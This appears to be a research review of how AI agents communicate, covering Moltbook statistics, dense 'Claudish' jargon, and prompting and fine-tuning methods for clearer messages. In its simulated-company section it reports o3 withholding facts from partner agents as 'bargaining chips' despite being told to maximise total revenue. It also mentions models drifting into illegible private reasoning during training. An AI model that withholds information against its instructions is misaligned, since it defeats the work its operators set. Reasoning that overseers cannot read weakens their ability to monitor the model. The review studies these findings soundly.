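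Moltbook, a copy of the discussion site Reddit for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five of its communities with the Reddit communities of the same name over two weeks. The agents' comments contained 30% fewer emotional words, 28% fewer social words and 34% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe". Words about insight, such as "think" and "know", were 41% more common, while words expressing certainty, such as "always", were 31% rarer. Goyal and colleagues describe a shift from exploring ideas to asserting them, but the drop in certainty words makes that reading doubtful.

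Much of the writing on Moltbook hardly counts as conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that in the site's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments got no reply, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of popular templates, and 9.4% of messages contained the phrase "my human". *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), covering 17.7 million comments up to the end of July, still found that one-way broadcasts dominated.

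It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from the models. An agent's owner writes its instructions. The most active 1% of accounts in Goyal and colleagues' data produced 47.7% of the content. *When Agents Talk* (2026) mentions research that attributes some of the site's best-known themes, including religion and hostility to humans, to people directing the agents.

### The claim that newer models write for models

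In 2026, users of coding agents began to make a complaint that turns the original argument around. They said that agents' reports had become so dense and so full of private terms that people couldn't follow them. Some concluded that developers now train models mainly to write for other models, at the expense of human readers. Most of the support for this is argument and anecdote. Its proponents suggest several mechanisms:

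- **Practice with model readers:** During training on long tasks, an agent may write to subagents, to model graders and to later instances of itself that continue from a summary.
- **Graders with too much context:** A grader that has seen everything the agent did can understand a report that leaves out half the story, so the agent has little reason to explain itself.
- **Graders with odd tastes:** Learning Library's *Why GPT-5 Writes Like a Robot* describes experiments in which GPT-5 gave high ratings to ornate nonsense. A model trained on such ratings would learn to write the same way.
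- **Pressure to be dense:** Training for mathematics, code and reasoning may reward packing information into few words, whoever reads them.

One developer's agent wrote about a "3-submission backtest budget" and a "deception-affordance example", and the developer had to ask what it meant each time. Another agent updated a program's documentation to say that all eight steps now ran, which made little sense to anyone who didn't know that an earlier version ran only the first step. According to Blockchain.News' *Claude agents develop dialect in long tasks* (2026), the academic Ethan Mollick observed that the jargon grows during long runs with several Claude agents, as they pick up each other's phrases. MCP Directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* describes a similar complaint on Reddit with more than 700 upvotes.

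Users call the style "Claudish". *Compile by Training* (2026) lists its typical features, including explicit contrasts, metaphors of gates and boundaries, and compounds ending in "-shaped" or "-gated". It also presents a tool that translates between Claudish and plain English.

### Measurements, laboratory statements and replies

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, provide the most direct measurements. They looked for features that are known to slow readers down, and compared models' wording with paraphrases of the same content. Frontier models overused several of them:

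- rare word sequences
- nouns turned into verbs, as in "to gate a release"
- lifeless things as the subjects of sentences
- clauses that drop "that", as in "the file the agent changed"

The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations, and models differed noticeably. According to *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026), the researchers blame training for goals such as mathematics and code, which favours density over successful communication. If they are right, a model could learn to write densely without ever exchanging a message with another model.

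Anthropic found invented jargon when it used models to summarise and review several hundred thousand transcripts from its own training, according to a passage quoted in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*. In a few reinforcement learning environments, the model's reasoning became illegible over long runs, with made-up terms, unusual punctuation and emojis. The model typically returned to legible language shortly before it used a tool or answered a person. Private language can develop during training, then, but most of this kind seems to have stayed in the reasoning. Agents often start subagents by calling a tool, so their briefs to subagents may also be in ordinary language.

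Code comments, the notes that explain a program to its readers, are a more ambiguous measure. In *Why does GPT write 5x more code than Claude?*, Anthropic's model Fable sorted the lines of programs that different models had written to solve a set of tasks. Comments made up 10% to 15% of the lines from several 2025 models, but only 2.6% from GPT-5.4 and 1.7% from Claude Opus 4.8. This drop may not mean that newer models explain less to people, since few readers need comments in a solution to a test problem, and some users complain that Claude writes far too many in real projects.

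Some users complain that agents' prose is too dense, while others complain that it is too wordy. A report can have both faults, for example by explaining an obvious step at length and leaving a crucial term undefined. An agent writing efficiently for another model would define the term and skip the explanation of the obvious step.

Yuntian Deng, one of the translator's creators, doubts that the vocabulary is invented. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, he explains that many of the words come from existing technical fields, but Claude uses them unusually often and combines them unusually tightly. People who work with agents every day also learn the style, and Deng has caught himself calling things "byte-identical". This makes Claudish look more like professional jargon than a code for machines.

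The style also seems to respond to further training. Anthropic promised clearer communication in Claude Fable 5.1, and a tester at Every, a technology publication, liked its writing after feeling "burned" by the two previous Claude models. This is one person's impression, so it is only weak evidence that models can be trained as agents without their prose becoming dense.

An agent that has worked on a problem for nine hours needs short names for the things it keeps mentioning. These private terms become a problem only when the agent uses them with a reader who didn't see that work.

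### What the claim does to the original argument

The original argument assumed that models learn to please human readers and get little practice with other models. That fits the chat models of 2023 fairly well, but fits the agents of 2026 less well if the users' account of recent training is right. In that case, the harm may now fall mainly on people.

The proposed mechanisms lead to different predictions about messages between models. Real practice with subagents should teach a model to include what the receiver needs, because a subagent with a poor brief will fail at its task. A model trained with a grader that has seen the whole job would instead learn to leave out context, and a new subagent would find its messages as hard to follow as a person would.

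Researchers could test this by giving an agent's final report to three readers who missed the work: a person, a new instance of the same model, and a new instance of another company's model. Each would then try to carry out the next step. If both models succeed and the person fails, the agent has learned to write for models in general. If only the instance of the same model succeeds, the agent relies on habits that the two instances share. If all three fail, the agent probably writes for a reader who already knows what happened.

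In the tangram results, GPT-5 reached 99% with a copy of itself but 70% with people, which fits either of the first two outcomes. GPT-5.2 had difficulty with Claude and Gemini, which makes shared habits the more likely explanation. But these are older models playing picture games, and the results might differ for an agent's report after a long job.

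## Repair without retraining: instructions, examples and opening turns

The easiest way to change how a model writes to its partners is to change its prompt. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, sorts prompts for agents into instructions, demonstrations, goals and context. Suppose two agents are seating guests at a wedding, and one has the guest list while the other has the floor plan. Their developer could give them a protocol, such as "name the table before you move anyone". The developer could also show them a conversation in which two other agents did the task well, or have a stronger model write the first message so that they continue from a good start.

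If a few lines of text repair a failure, the model already had the ability and just didn't use it by default. This fits equally well with alignment tuning having taught the model bad habits and with the model lacking practice. A successful prompt is therefore useful to a developer but doesn't show much about the cause.

### Asking for shorter messages

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested how much prompting a model needs before it shortens its descriptions the way people do. In their reference game, a sender described each of four similar pictures six times, and GPT-4 played the receiver. The senders were GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, all now long out of date. Hua and Artzi gave them increasingly explicit prompts and compared the results with records of 54 games between people.

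| What the prompt asked for | What the senders did |
|---|---|
| Only the rules of the game | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages over time; IDEFICS and LLaVA repeated themselves |
| Enough information and no more, given how the game is going (Grice's maxim of quantity) | GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages, GPT-4 much less than people do |
| Shorter messages every round | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their messages but kept changing the words |
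| Shorter messages that reuse earlier words, then no more changes | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their messages and settled on stable wording |

The changing words undid much of the benefit of shorter messages. Suppose a sender writes "the striped armchair by the window", then "striped armchair", then "retro seat". The receiver can match "striped armchair" to the earlier message, but has to look at all the pictures again to work out "retro seat". Hua and Artzi measured this with a score that counts the words a sender has added or replaced since its last message about the same picture, relative to message length. Dropped words don't count, so "striped armchair" scores zero, while both words of "retro seat" count as new. With the third prompt, the models often switched words even when the message was already too short to cut, which kept a convention from forming.

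IDEFICS and LLaVA, by contrast, kept repeating their first descriptions when told to shorten them. Hua and Artzi gave both models two versions of each human game, the original and one in which the sender repeated its first messages throughout. Both models assigned the repetitive version a higher probability in all 54 games. In-context learning often works by continuing a pattern, and a long description is as easy to repeat as a short one. Forming a convention requires gradual change, which is harder to learn from a transcript.

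Hua and Artzi doubted that prompting was the solution because their most successful prompt only makes sense in a reference game. For example, a coding agent told to make every message shorter than the last would soon leave out file names. Among newer models, a prompt for brevity worked on GPT-5 in the tangram game but not on GPT-5.2 in the basket game.

### Agents that can't share and agents that won't

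A prompt about style can't help if an agent never sends what its partner needs. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a simulated company to find out why agents fail to send needed information. Ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 facts, and a public directory lists who has what. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four facts. Agents can ask for facts, send them and submit finished tasks. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Sending a fact is free, and the sender keeps its own copy. The prompt tells the agents to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

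A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and OpenAI's o3 reached 17%. To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. A low score when software makes all the requests suggests that the agents withhold facts. If software answers all the requests instead, a low score suggests that the agents fail to ask for what they need or to submit their work.

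They then tried two repairs. One was a three-step protocol: request all the information you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. The other was a bonus of $1,000 for each fact sent.

| Model | Share of maximum: normal | Requests automated | Answers automated | Change with protocol | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |
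| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols roughly double the output of models that lack competence, while small incentives help those that withhold information. The evidence for incentives is strongest for o3, whose output rose from 34 tasks to 100. About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding or leverage, and in one it called a fact "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no trading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes.

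The conclusion about protocols is less clear. GPT-5 mini gained the most from the protocol, although the automation test suggests that it withholds information. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, which had the clearest trouble with asking and submitting, gained 21% and 64% respectively, though GPT-4.1 mini still finished only 19 tasks. The protocol probably helped with both problems because it also tells agents to answer requests.

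The automation test may also misjudge some models. o3-mini did much worse when software made its requests (17%) than when it had to make them itself (50%), which is odd if the software only made the task easier. Its notes contained almost no mention of withholding information. It also submitted just 61% of the tasks it had the facts for, compared with 95% normally. It may simply have been unable to handle so many automatic requests.

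The bonus is a kind of prompt, because it involves no training and the money exists only as numbers in the text. o3's response suggests that its own score influenced it more than the instruction about total revenue did. The withholding doesn't fit the argument about human approval very well, because a model that has learned to please whoever writes to it should, if anything, answer requests too readily. But all eight models were tuned, so the study can't show whether tuning caused the withholding or reduced it.

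Yadav and colleagues also tried hiding public notices, other agents' revenues and each agent's own earlier notes. GPT-4.1 mini's output rose from 12 tasks to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell 15%. It's hard to know which of the three omissions mattered.

### Letting a stronger model open the conversation

In the maze task, where two models must combine half-maps and agree on a route, pairs did better when the stronger model wrote first. Davidson and colleagues used this finding in a repair called relay inference. A strong model (o3) and a weak one (GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) talk for the first 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns, then a second copy of the weak model replaces the strong one. If the handover comes after two turns, the strong model writes only the opening message. The researchers ran at least 100 conversations for each pairing and handover point.

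One message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weak models. Davidson and colleagues published the relay scores only as curves, but they reported numerical scores for pairs without a handover, which give a rough idea of the possible gain.

| Who wrote | Average score | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini first, o3 second, no handover | 0.62 | 31% |
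| o3 first, GPT-4.1 mini second, no handover | 0.77 | 52% |

They also tried the reverse order, in which two weak models started and o3 later replaced one of them. The longer the weak models had talked, the less o3 could recover. In the first version of the study, Davidson and colleagues reported that o3 struggled after four turns. A developer who can afford only a few messages from an expensive model should therefore use them at the start.

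The opening contained o3's usual map listing, coordinates and questions. It couldn't give away the route, because o3 had seen only its own half of the map. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 mini answered cell by cell in the same notation, even listing (1,−1), which lies outside the maze, as an invalid coordinate. That looks more like filling in a form than planning, but the answer gave o3 the information it had asked for.

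### Why opening turns work as examples

The chat format helps to explain why one message can have such a lasting effect. In the maze study, each model's own messages appeared in assistant turns and its partner's in user turns. When a copy of GPT-4.1 mini took over from o3, o3's opening appeared in an assistant turn, as if the copy had written it, followed by the partner's orderly reply. The copy therefore started with a complete example of a good exchange between two models about the maze it had to solve, which made it easy to continue in the same style.

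When o3 joins after several vague turns, some of the vague messages appear as its own, and it recovers little. Davidson and colleagues think the same tendency to imitate its partner's style probably explains this. Models also imitated length, on average writing longer messages to partners that were usually wordy than to partners that were usually brief.

However, the opening gives the partner information as well as an example. Once o3 has listed its half of the map, its partner has both halves and could plan the whole route alone. Two tests would separate these effects. In one, the weak models would first read an o3 opening about a different maze, which shows the style but contains no useful facts. In the other, a program would supply the half-map as a bare list. If only the list helped, relay inference would mainly be a way to ensure that one model shares its half of the map.

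The 2026 conference version of the study refers to "mitigations", but it tests only the relay and the choice of who starts. Its analysis of grounding is observational, so it doesn't show that telling weak models to share their maps would work. Adding a single line to the prompt would be an obvious and easy way to test this.

### Examples from other conversations

A developer could also paste example dialogues into the prompt before the agents start. Few controlled tests of this exist. In one, *Improving Cooperation in Collaborative Embodied AI* (Suprabha, Nagesh and colleagues, 2025), two agents did household chores, such as clearing away plates and forks, in a simulated home. The prompt for writing messages contained no example, one short example dialogue, or an example with several turns. Four small models each did ten runs per prompt.

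| Model | Steps needed: none / one / several | Messages exchanged: none / one / several |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.7 / 71.6 / 69.3 | 9.6 / 7.0 / 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7 / 74.5 / 68.8 | 6.8 / 7.3 / 5.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1 / 91.1 / 100.0 | 15.6 / 12.5 / 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 85.4 / 87.7 / 90.3 | 3.1 / 2.8 / 3.2 |

The longer example cut the steps by 18% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, did little for Mistral and made DeepSeek slightly slower. DeepSeek also kept putting its private reasoning into messages even when the prompt told it not to. Ten runs is very few, and one of Gemma's results suggests a lot of noise. One example dialogue helped Gemma, and so did an instruction to leave out explanations, but using both took more steps (87.7) than using neither.

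In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) compared giving models examples with giving them a stated principle, using recent models and partners from different companies. In their main game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which.

- Alice can switch a light on or leave it off as a free signal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10.
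- She can pay 5 points to remove a wall, so that Bob sees the animal. The pair then earns 5.
- She can end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for half a point.

"Light on" could mean cat or dog, and the players can't agree on a meaning beforehand. If they choose independently, signaling earns 0 on average, so removing the wall is the sensible choice. But in one game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2 decided it naturally meant dog.

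The researchers then ran every combination of four models under three conditions. Pairs averaged 3.3 points with no help and 4.3 with worked examples from three other games. When the researchers instead gave each agent a short principle, to avoid any signal it could swap for an equivalent one, every pair earned exactly 5 points in every game.

The averages make the examples look slightly more helpful than they were. DeepSeek V3.2 earned 7 points with two of its partners, which required sometimes gambling on the light and guessing right, and it averaged −1 with a copy of itself. With five games per pair, Hayler and colleagues couldn't tell whether the examples helped at all. They suggest that a model has to work out the principle behind an example before it can use it in a new game, while a written principle removes that step. The opening turns in the maze study also avoid this problem, because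 they come from the same task.

A developer would most like to know whether giving current models a few good handover notes or briefs written by other models helps their partners do better on a different job. Neither study tests this directly, and nobody else seems to have measured it. Suprabha and colleagues used free dialogue but small models, while the examples from Hayler and colleagues were moves in a game.

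### What prompting costs

An agent rereads its prompt and the whole conversation every time it writes. In the maze study, conversations usually took 20 to 40 messages, typically under 100 tokens each. In a conversation of 30 messages with 100 tokens each, the models read about 43,500 tokens in total, excluding the instructions. Lengthening the opening message from 100 to 300 tokens adds 200 tokens to each of the 29 later turns, for a total of 5,800, or 13%. Adding 1,000 tokens of example dialogue to the prompt adds 30,000, or 69%.

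A good prompt can also reduce the number of messages agents need. In the simulated company, the three-step protocol cut GPT-5 mini's messages per finished task from 10.6 to 3.3. The agents completed twice as many tasks while sending roughly 520 messages instead of 830. For o3, messages per task fell from 29 to 16. Extra messages often achieve little. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark that gave four models identical prompts, found that more communication did not mean better collaboration. Even for the best model, less than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success.

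Spending tokens on more reasoning is less reliable. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5 mini earned 3.2 points with low reasoning effort and 0.9 with high effort, apparently because the longer reasoning led it to conclude wrongly that a shared code existed. With the written principle, it earned 4.5 points at low effort and 4.9 at high effort. Claude Opus 5 did benefit from more reasoning. Without the principle, it removed the wall in 0% of cases at low effort and 74% at high effort.

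### Which repairs survive a new partner

Prompting works best when a model can do the right thing but doesn't do it by default. This seems to be true of answering requests, stating a coordinate system and reusing an earlier phrase. Prompting helps much less when a model can't keep track of the task, as with GPT-4.1 mini, which completed 19 of a possible 204 tasks.

Most of the gains come from agents that shared both a model and a prompt. Yadav and colleagues always used ten copies of one model, and the relay ended with two copies of the weak one. Hayler and colleagues did mix models, but they gave both partners the principle. The pair would still earn 5 points if only Alice had it, because Bob would see the animal regardless of his prompt. If only Bob had it, he would probably decline to guess when Alice used the light, and the pair would get half a point. This suggests that a prompt works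 best with a new partner when it makes the sender's message clear to a receiver with no special knowledge.

Conventions that form during a game can be harder for a newcomer to understand. Hua and Artzi had GPT-4 act as the receiver for people's recorded descriptions, which got shorter over the game. Its accuracy rose from 89% in the first round to 91% in the last when it could read the earlier rounds, but fell from 88% to 84% when it saw each description alone, as a newcomer would. The loss is small, but GPT-4 only had to choose among four everyday pictures. The private terms an agent develops over a long job would probably be harder to guess.

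Telling a model about its partner can also backfire. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases when it was given no information about Bob. When Hayler and colleagues told it that Bob was an identical copy, this fell to 5%, because it relied on the copy to interpret the light the same way, which the copies did not do consistently.

A cautious prompt can also lower scores. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs for a longer game, in which partners could build up a code over several rounds. With the principle in the prompt, the average score of a program playing with itself fell from 96 to 63, as the players kept choosing the safe option. When programs by different models played together, the average rose from 25 to 36, although the 25 is very uncertain. A team that always works with the same partners may therefore do better without the principle, while an agent that often works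 with unfamiliar partners probably needs it.

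## Fine-tuning a model to send shorter and clearer messages

Developers have to prompt a model again for every new task, and the prompts that best taught models to form conventions only made sense in a reference game. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, could make forming conventions a default. Two teams have used it to teach models to shorten their descriptions as a conversation goes on, one with examples from television scripts and the other with examples from games between models.

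### Pairs from television scripts

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) started with 2,000 television scripts, because characters often introduce something with a long phrase and later refer to it with a short one. They used a program to find phrases that refer to the same thing, then used those phrases to make pairs of replies that differ in a single phrase.

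One pair comes from the comedy *Frasier*, in which a radio host mentions "the Seattle Christmas parade". When he signs off, he tells his listeners he will see them at "the parade" in the preferred reply, but repeats the full name in the rejected one. The team built 11,106 such pairs. Training on these alone might teach a model to use short phrases even for things its partner has never heard of, so the team added 10,135 pairs about first mentions, in which the full phrase is preferred to the short one.

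They also gave the model a new token to write just before any phrase that refers to something already mentioned. This token makes the model decide whether its partner knows about the thing before it chooses its words. In additional preference pairs, the rejected reply left out the token or put it before a first mention.

Training had two stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to use the marker, with the loss

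$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\frac{\omega}{|N|-|M|}\sum_{t\notin M}D_{\text{JS}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here N is the set of all tokens in the reply and M is the set of markers among them. The first sum rewards the model for writing the marker in the right places. D_JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen original, and is 0 if they haven't moved. The second sum therefore discourages the model from changing its ordinary words at this stage. The constant ω, set to 20, controls the strength of this penalty.

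The second stage was preference optimisation on all the pairs, with a relative of DPO called APO-zero:

$$L_{\text{APO}}=-\sigma(r(x,y_+))+\sigma(r(x,y_-)),\qquad r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO's loss depends only on how much training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. The DPO loss would be the same if training instead halved the probability of the preferred reply and cut that of the rejected one to an eighth, even though the model would then be less likely to write the preferred reply. The APO loss is lower in the first case (−0.33) than in the second (−0.22). This matters here because the two replies in each pair are nearly identical, and earlier research found that such pairs can make DPO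 lower the probability of the preferred reply.

### Results in a word game and with documents

Hua and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them in a text-only reference game. The sender sees the names of four everyday items, such as a laundry basket, a dustpan, a cleaning bucket and a kitchen broom, and has to describe one without using any of those words. Each game has six rounds, and the sender describes every item once per round. The test used 47 sets of items, with GPT-4o-mini as the receiver.

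Before the training, Gemma and Llama did not form conventions, and neither did GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their messages often got longer, and they kept introducing new words for the same item. After the training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26% over the game, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. In one game, Gemma first called a kettle "the metal thing with the handle that you put water in" and eventually "the pot". The receiver's accuracy rose as the messages got shorter, and ended close to its accuracy with the models before the training.

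People still did much better, ending at 17.3 characters. But this human baseline is somewhat idealised. Hua and colleagues left out the 35.5% of human players who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the task required it.

The trained models also made odd mistakes. Gemma sometimes invented a location for an item, such as "next to the pipes", although the game contained only a list of words. In other games it repeated its first description six times.

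The other test used conversations about public services, such as vehicle registration, in which a human assistant had used a document to answer questions. Hua and colleagues found 481 places where the assistant had shortened an earlier phrase, and had each model write the reply instead. GPT-4o then judged whether the model's phrase or the person's was more concise. The table shows how often the model was at least as concise as the person, leaving out cases GPT-4o couldn't decide.

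| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with examples of shortening | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9% | 73.9% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 66.9% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 68.2% | not trained |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.7% | not trained |

This is a rare direct comparison between in-context learning and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the two open models by 7 and 9 points, while in-context examples raised them by 2 and 1. However, the test measures only how short the phrases are, and no reader had to act on them. The models are also old, and newer ones may learn more from examples.

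Training on the preferred replies alone didn't work, as those models copied their first description in every round of the word game. Without the first stage, Gemma scored 80.5% on the document test, slightly better than with the full method, but its messages in the word game got longer. The full method had little effect on the models' general abilities. Scores on a broad benchmark rose by 0.2 points for Gemma and fell by 0.8 for Llama.

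### Pairs from games between models

Vaduguru and colleagues used no human examples of shortening at all. They had two models play reference games with sets of four photographs and let the results decide which descriptions were better. Each turn worked as follows:

1. The sender sees the photographs, the game so far and the target, and writes four descriptions of the target.
2. The receiver guesses the target separately from each description.
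3. The shortest description that led to a right guess becomes the preferred one. It forms a pair with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. The program picks one of the four at random, adds it to the history and moves on to the next turn.

If u(t) is the description in attempt t, the preferred attempt t* is the successful one with the fewest words, and the pairs are

$$\{(t^*,t):\ |u(t)|>|u(t^*)|\ \text{ or the guess in } t \text{ was wrong}\}$$

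Suppose the target is a photograph of a dog on a sofa, and another photograph shows a dog on a lawn.

| Description | Words | Receiver's guess |
|---|---|---|
| "brown dog asleep on a grey sofa" | 7 | Right |
| "dog on grey sofa" | 4 | Right |
| "the animal near the window" | 5 | Wrong |
| "dog" | 1 | Wrong |

"Dog on grey sofa" ranks above the other three descriptions. Messages get shorter over time because the receiver can read the history. A few turns later, "sofa dog" may be enough for a right guess, and it then becomes the preferred description. The rule doesn't directly require this shortening, since it doesn't compare descriptions with those from earlier turns.

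Vaduguru and colleagues simulated 500 games of 20 turns each, then used IPO to train the sender, a base version of Gemma 3 12B, on the resulting preference pairs. In games with people, the trained model's descriptions of photographs got 41% shorter from the start of a game to the end, while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. A version for tangrams shortened its descriptions by 29%, while success rose by 27%.

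The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 never shortened its descriptions and kept changing its wording. People picked out photographs faster with the trained model, but they showed no clear preference between the models they had played with. Preference labels from these listeners would probably have given little indication that one model was easier to work with.

Over a game, the trained model also dropped the same kinds of words that people drop, using relatively fewer words such as "the" and "with" and keeping more nouns, verbs and adjectives. Untrained agents can also settle on stable expressions, but these tend to be long. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), the expressions that agents came to share were more than 30 tokens long, while people's rarely exceeded seven.

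Vaduguru and colleagues also trained versions with only half of the rule. One version was trained only on success, so in the dog example, "dog on grey sofa" and "brown dog asleep on a grey sofa" would never form a pair, because both worked. This version was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% over a game. Another version was trained only on length, which favors "dog" over any longer message. It wrote short messages that left the receiver, GPT-5 mini, with close to the 25% accuracy of random guessing.

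### Rewarding words by where a listener looks

Both of these methods judge a whole description at once. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) tried to work out which words were useful. When people hear a description of something in a picture, their eyes move towards it while the speaker is still talking. Wright and Suhr trained a model on about 17,000 recordings of these eye movements to predict where a person would look after each word. They then used this model as the receiver while training a sender, Molmo 7B, with reinforcement learning.

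One of their rewards pays for each word that moves the predicted gaze closer to the target:

$$r_t=\frac{d(g_{t-1})-d(g_t)}{d(g_0)}$$

Here d(g_t) is the distance between the gaze and the target after word t, and d(g_0) is the distance at the start. Suppose the gaze starts 100 pixels away. If "man" brings it to 40 pixels, the reward for that word is 0.6. If "in" changes nothing, its reward is 0, and if "pink" then brings the gaze onto the target, its reward is 0.4. Further words get no reward, even if they are accurate. The whole description gets a second reward if the gaze reaches the target at any point.

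Wright and Suhr tested the senders with people, who heard each description and clicked on the object they thought it meant.

| What the training rewarded | Correct object | Words | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| A machine receiver's final guess | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Gaze reaching the target at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze moving closer with each word | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
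| Descriptions written by people | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Training cut descriptions to 4.0 words in one sender and raised success to 80.0% in another, although the study's summary reports the two results together. The sender that used 4.0 words was about as successful as the untrained one, and the sender that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words. Matching the untrained sender's success with four words instead of fifteen is still a real improvement.

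The shorter messages came from judging the description word by word, not just from using a receiver trained on human data. When Wright and Suhr instead trained a receiver to predict only where the gaze ended up, the resulting sender wrote about 21 words per description.

Simpler methods did about as well or better. In tests with another model, Qwen2.5-VL, as the receiver, a sender rewarded only for success used 19.7 words per message and was right 61.9% of the time. Adding a small penalty for each word cut messages to 9.5 words, while accuracy fell only to 61.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on roughly 90 human descriptions shortened messages further, to 3.3 words, with 60.3% accuracy. Those descriptions came from the same collection as part of the test, which probably helped. Still, a developer who can collect a few good human examples may not need a model of human gaze.

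### When rewarding success makes messages longer

Vaduguru et al. and Wright and Suhr both found that rewarding success alone led to longer messages. Extra details rarely make a description wrong and sometimes help, so a reward that ignores length does little to discourage them.

*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (Chaudhuri and Ghosh, 2026) reports a similar result on a harder task. Several senders each saw one view of a scene and wrote a message to a receiver, which saw no pictures and had to answer a question about the scene. The prompt limited each message to 60 words, but the reward depended only on the probability the receiver assigned to the right answer. The most accurate sender averaged 108 words. On questions that needed the pictures, its receiver was right 35.2% of the time, up from 28.7% before training. A sender trained with a slightly different reward averaged 49 words, and its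 receiver was right 34.7% of the time, so the extra words gained at most half a percentage point.

The same study tried 27 ways of organising the exchange without training, such as letting the senders question each other or giving them fixed roles. The best one within the budget closed about a fifth of the gap to a single model that could see every view, while training closed 60% to 65% of it.

However, rewarding success doesn't always lengthen messages. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, trained LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, to describe one of three balls in a room so that a partner who saw the room from a different position could identify it. The best training method raised success with human listeners from 58.9% to 69.3% and cut the descriptions from 61.1 to 15.6 tokens, about the length that people used. All of the training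 methods shortened the descriptions, although none penalised length.

The difference may come from how bad the original messages were. LLaVA often described the target's position relative to other objects, and people picked the right ball after only 61% of those descriptions. Removing a wrong or confusing detail makes a message shorter and more successful. Once most of the details are accurate, shortening the messages requires an incentive other than success.

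The best method also got more information from mistakes. When a listener picked the wrong ball, training treated the description as fitting that ball better than the intended one. A reward that only counted correct picks raised success less and left the descriptions at 42 to 55 tokens.

### What these repairs say about alignment tuning

These improvements came from much the same kind of training that is suspected of causing the problem. Hua and colleagues used a relative of DPO, the method that made Mistral's timing of questions and acknowledgements less like people's. Vaduguru and colleagues used IPO, one of the two methods for which Nath and colleagues proved that training does not account for how a partner changes the message. IPO still taught the model to adapt to its partner, because the partner's guesses determined which descriptions were preferred.

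Preference optimisation can therefore repair communication when the preference pairs favour messages that communicate well. This suggests that any harm it does comes mainly from the choice of pairs, so developers can keep their methods and add pairs of this kind.

The benefit of this training doesn't show that ordinary preference data caused the failure to form conventions, because the training would help whether a model had unlearned how to shorten its messages or had never learned. Evidence from base models suggests that they never learned. The base version of Gemma 3, which had no alignment tuning, also failed to form conventions in the tangram games. Jones and colleagues also mention earlier work in which pretrained models failed to develop conventions without explicit training. They suggest that human feedback could even make models adopt a partner's expressions more readily, if people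 prefer replies that follow Grice's maxims. Alignment tuning could still cause some of the extra words, but the failure to drop them over time seems to begin before it.

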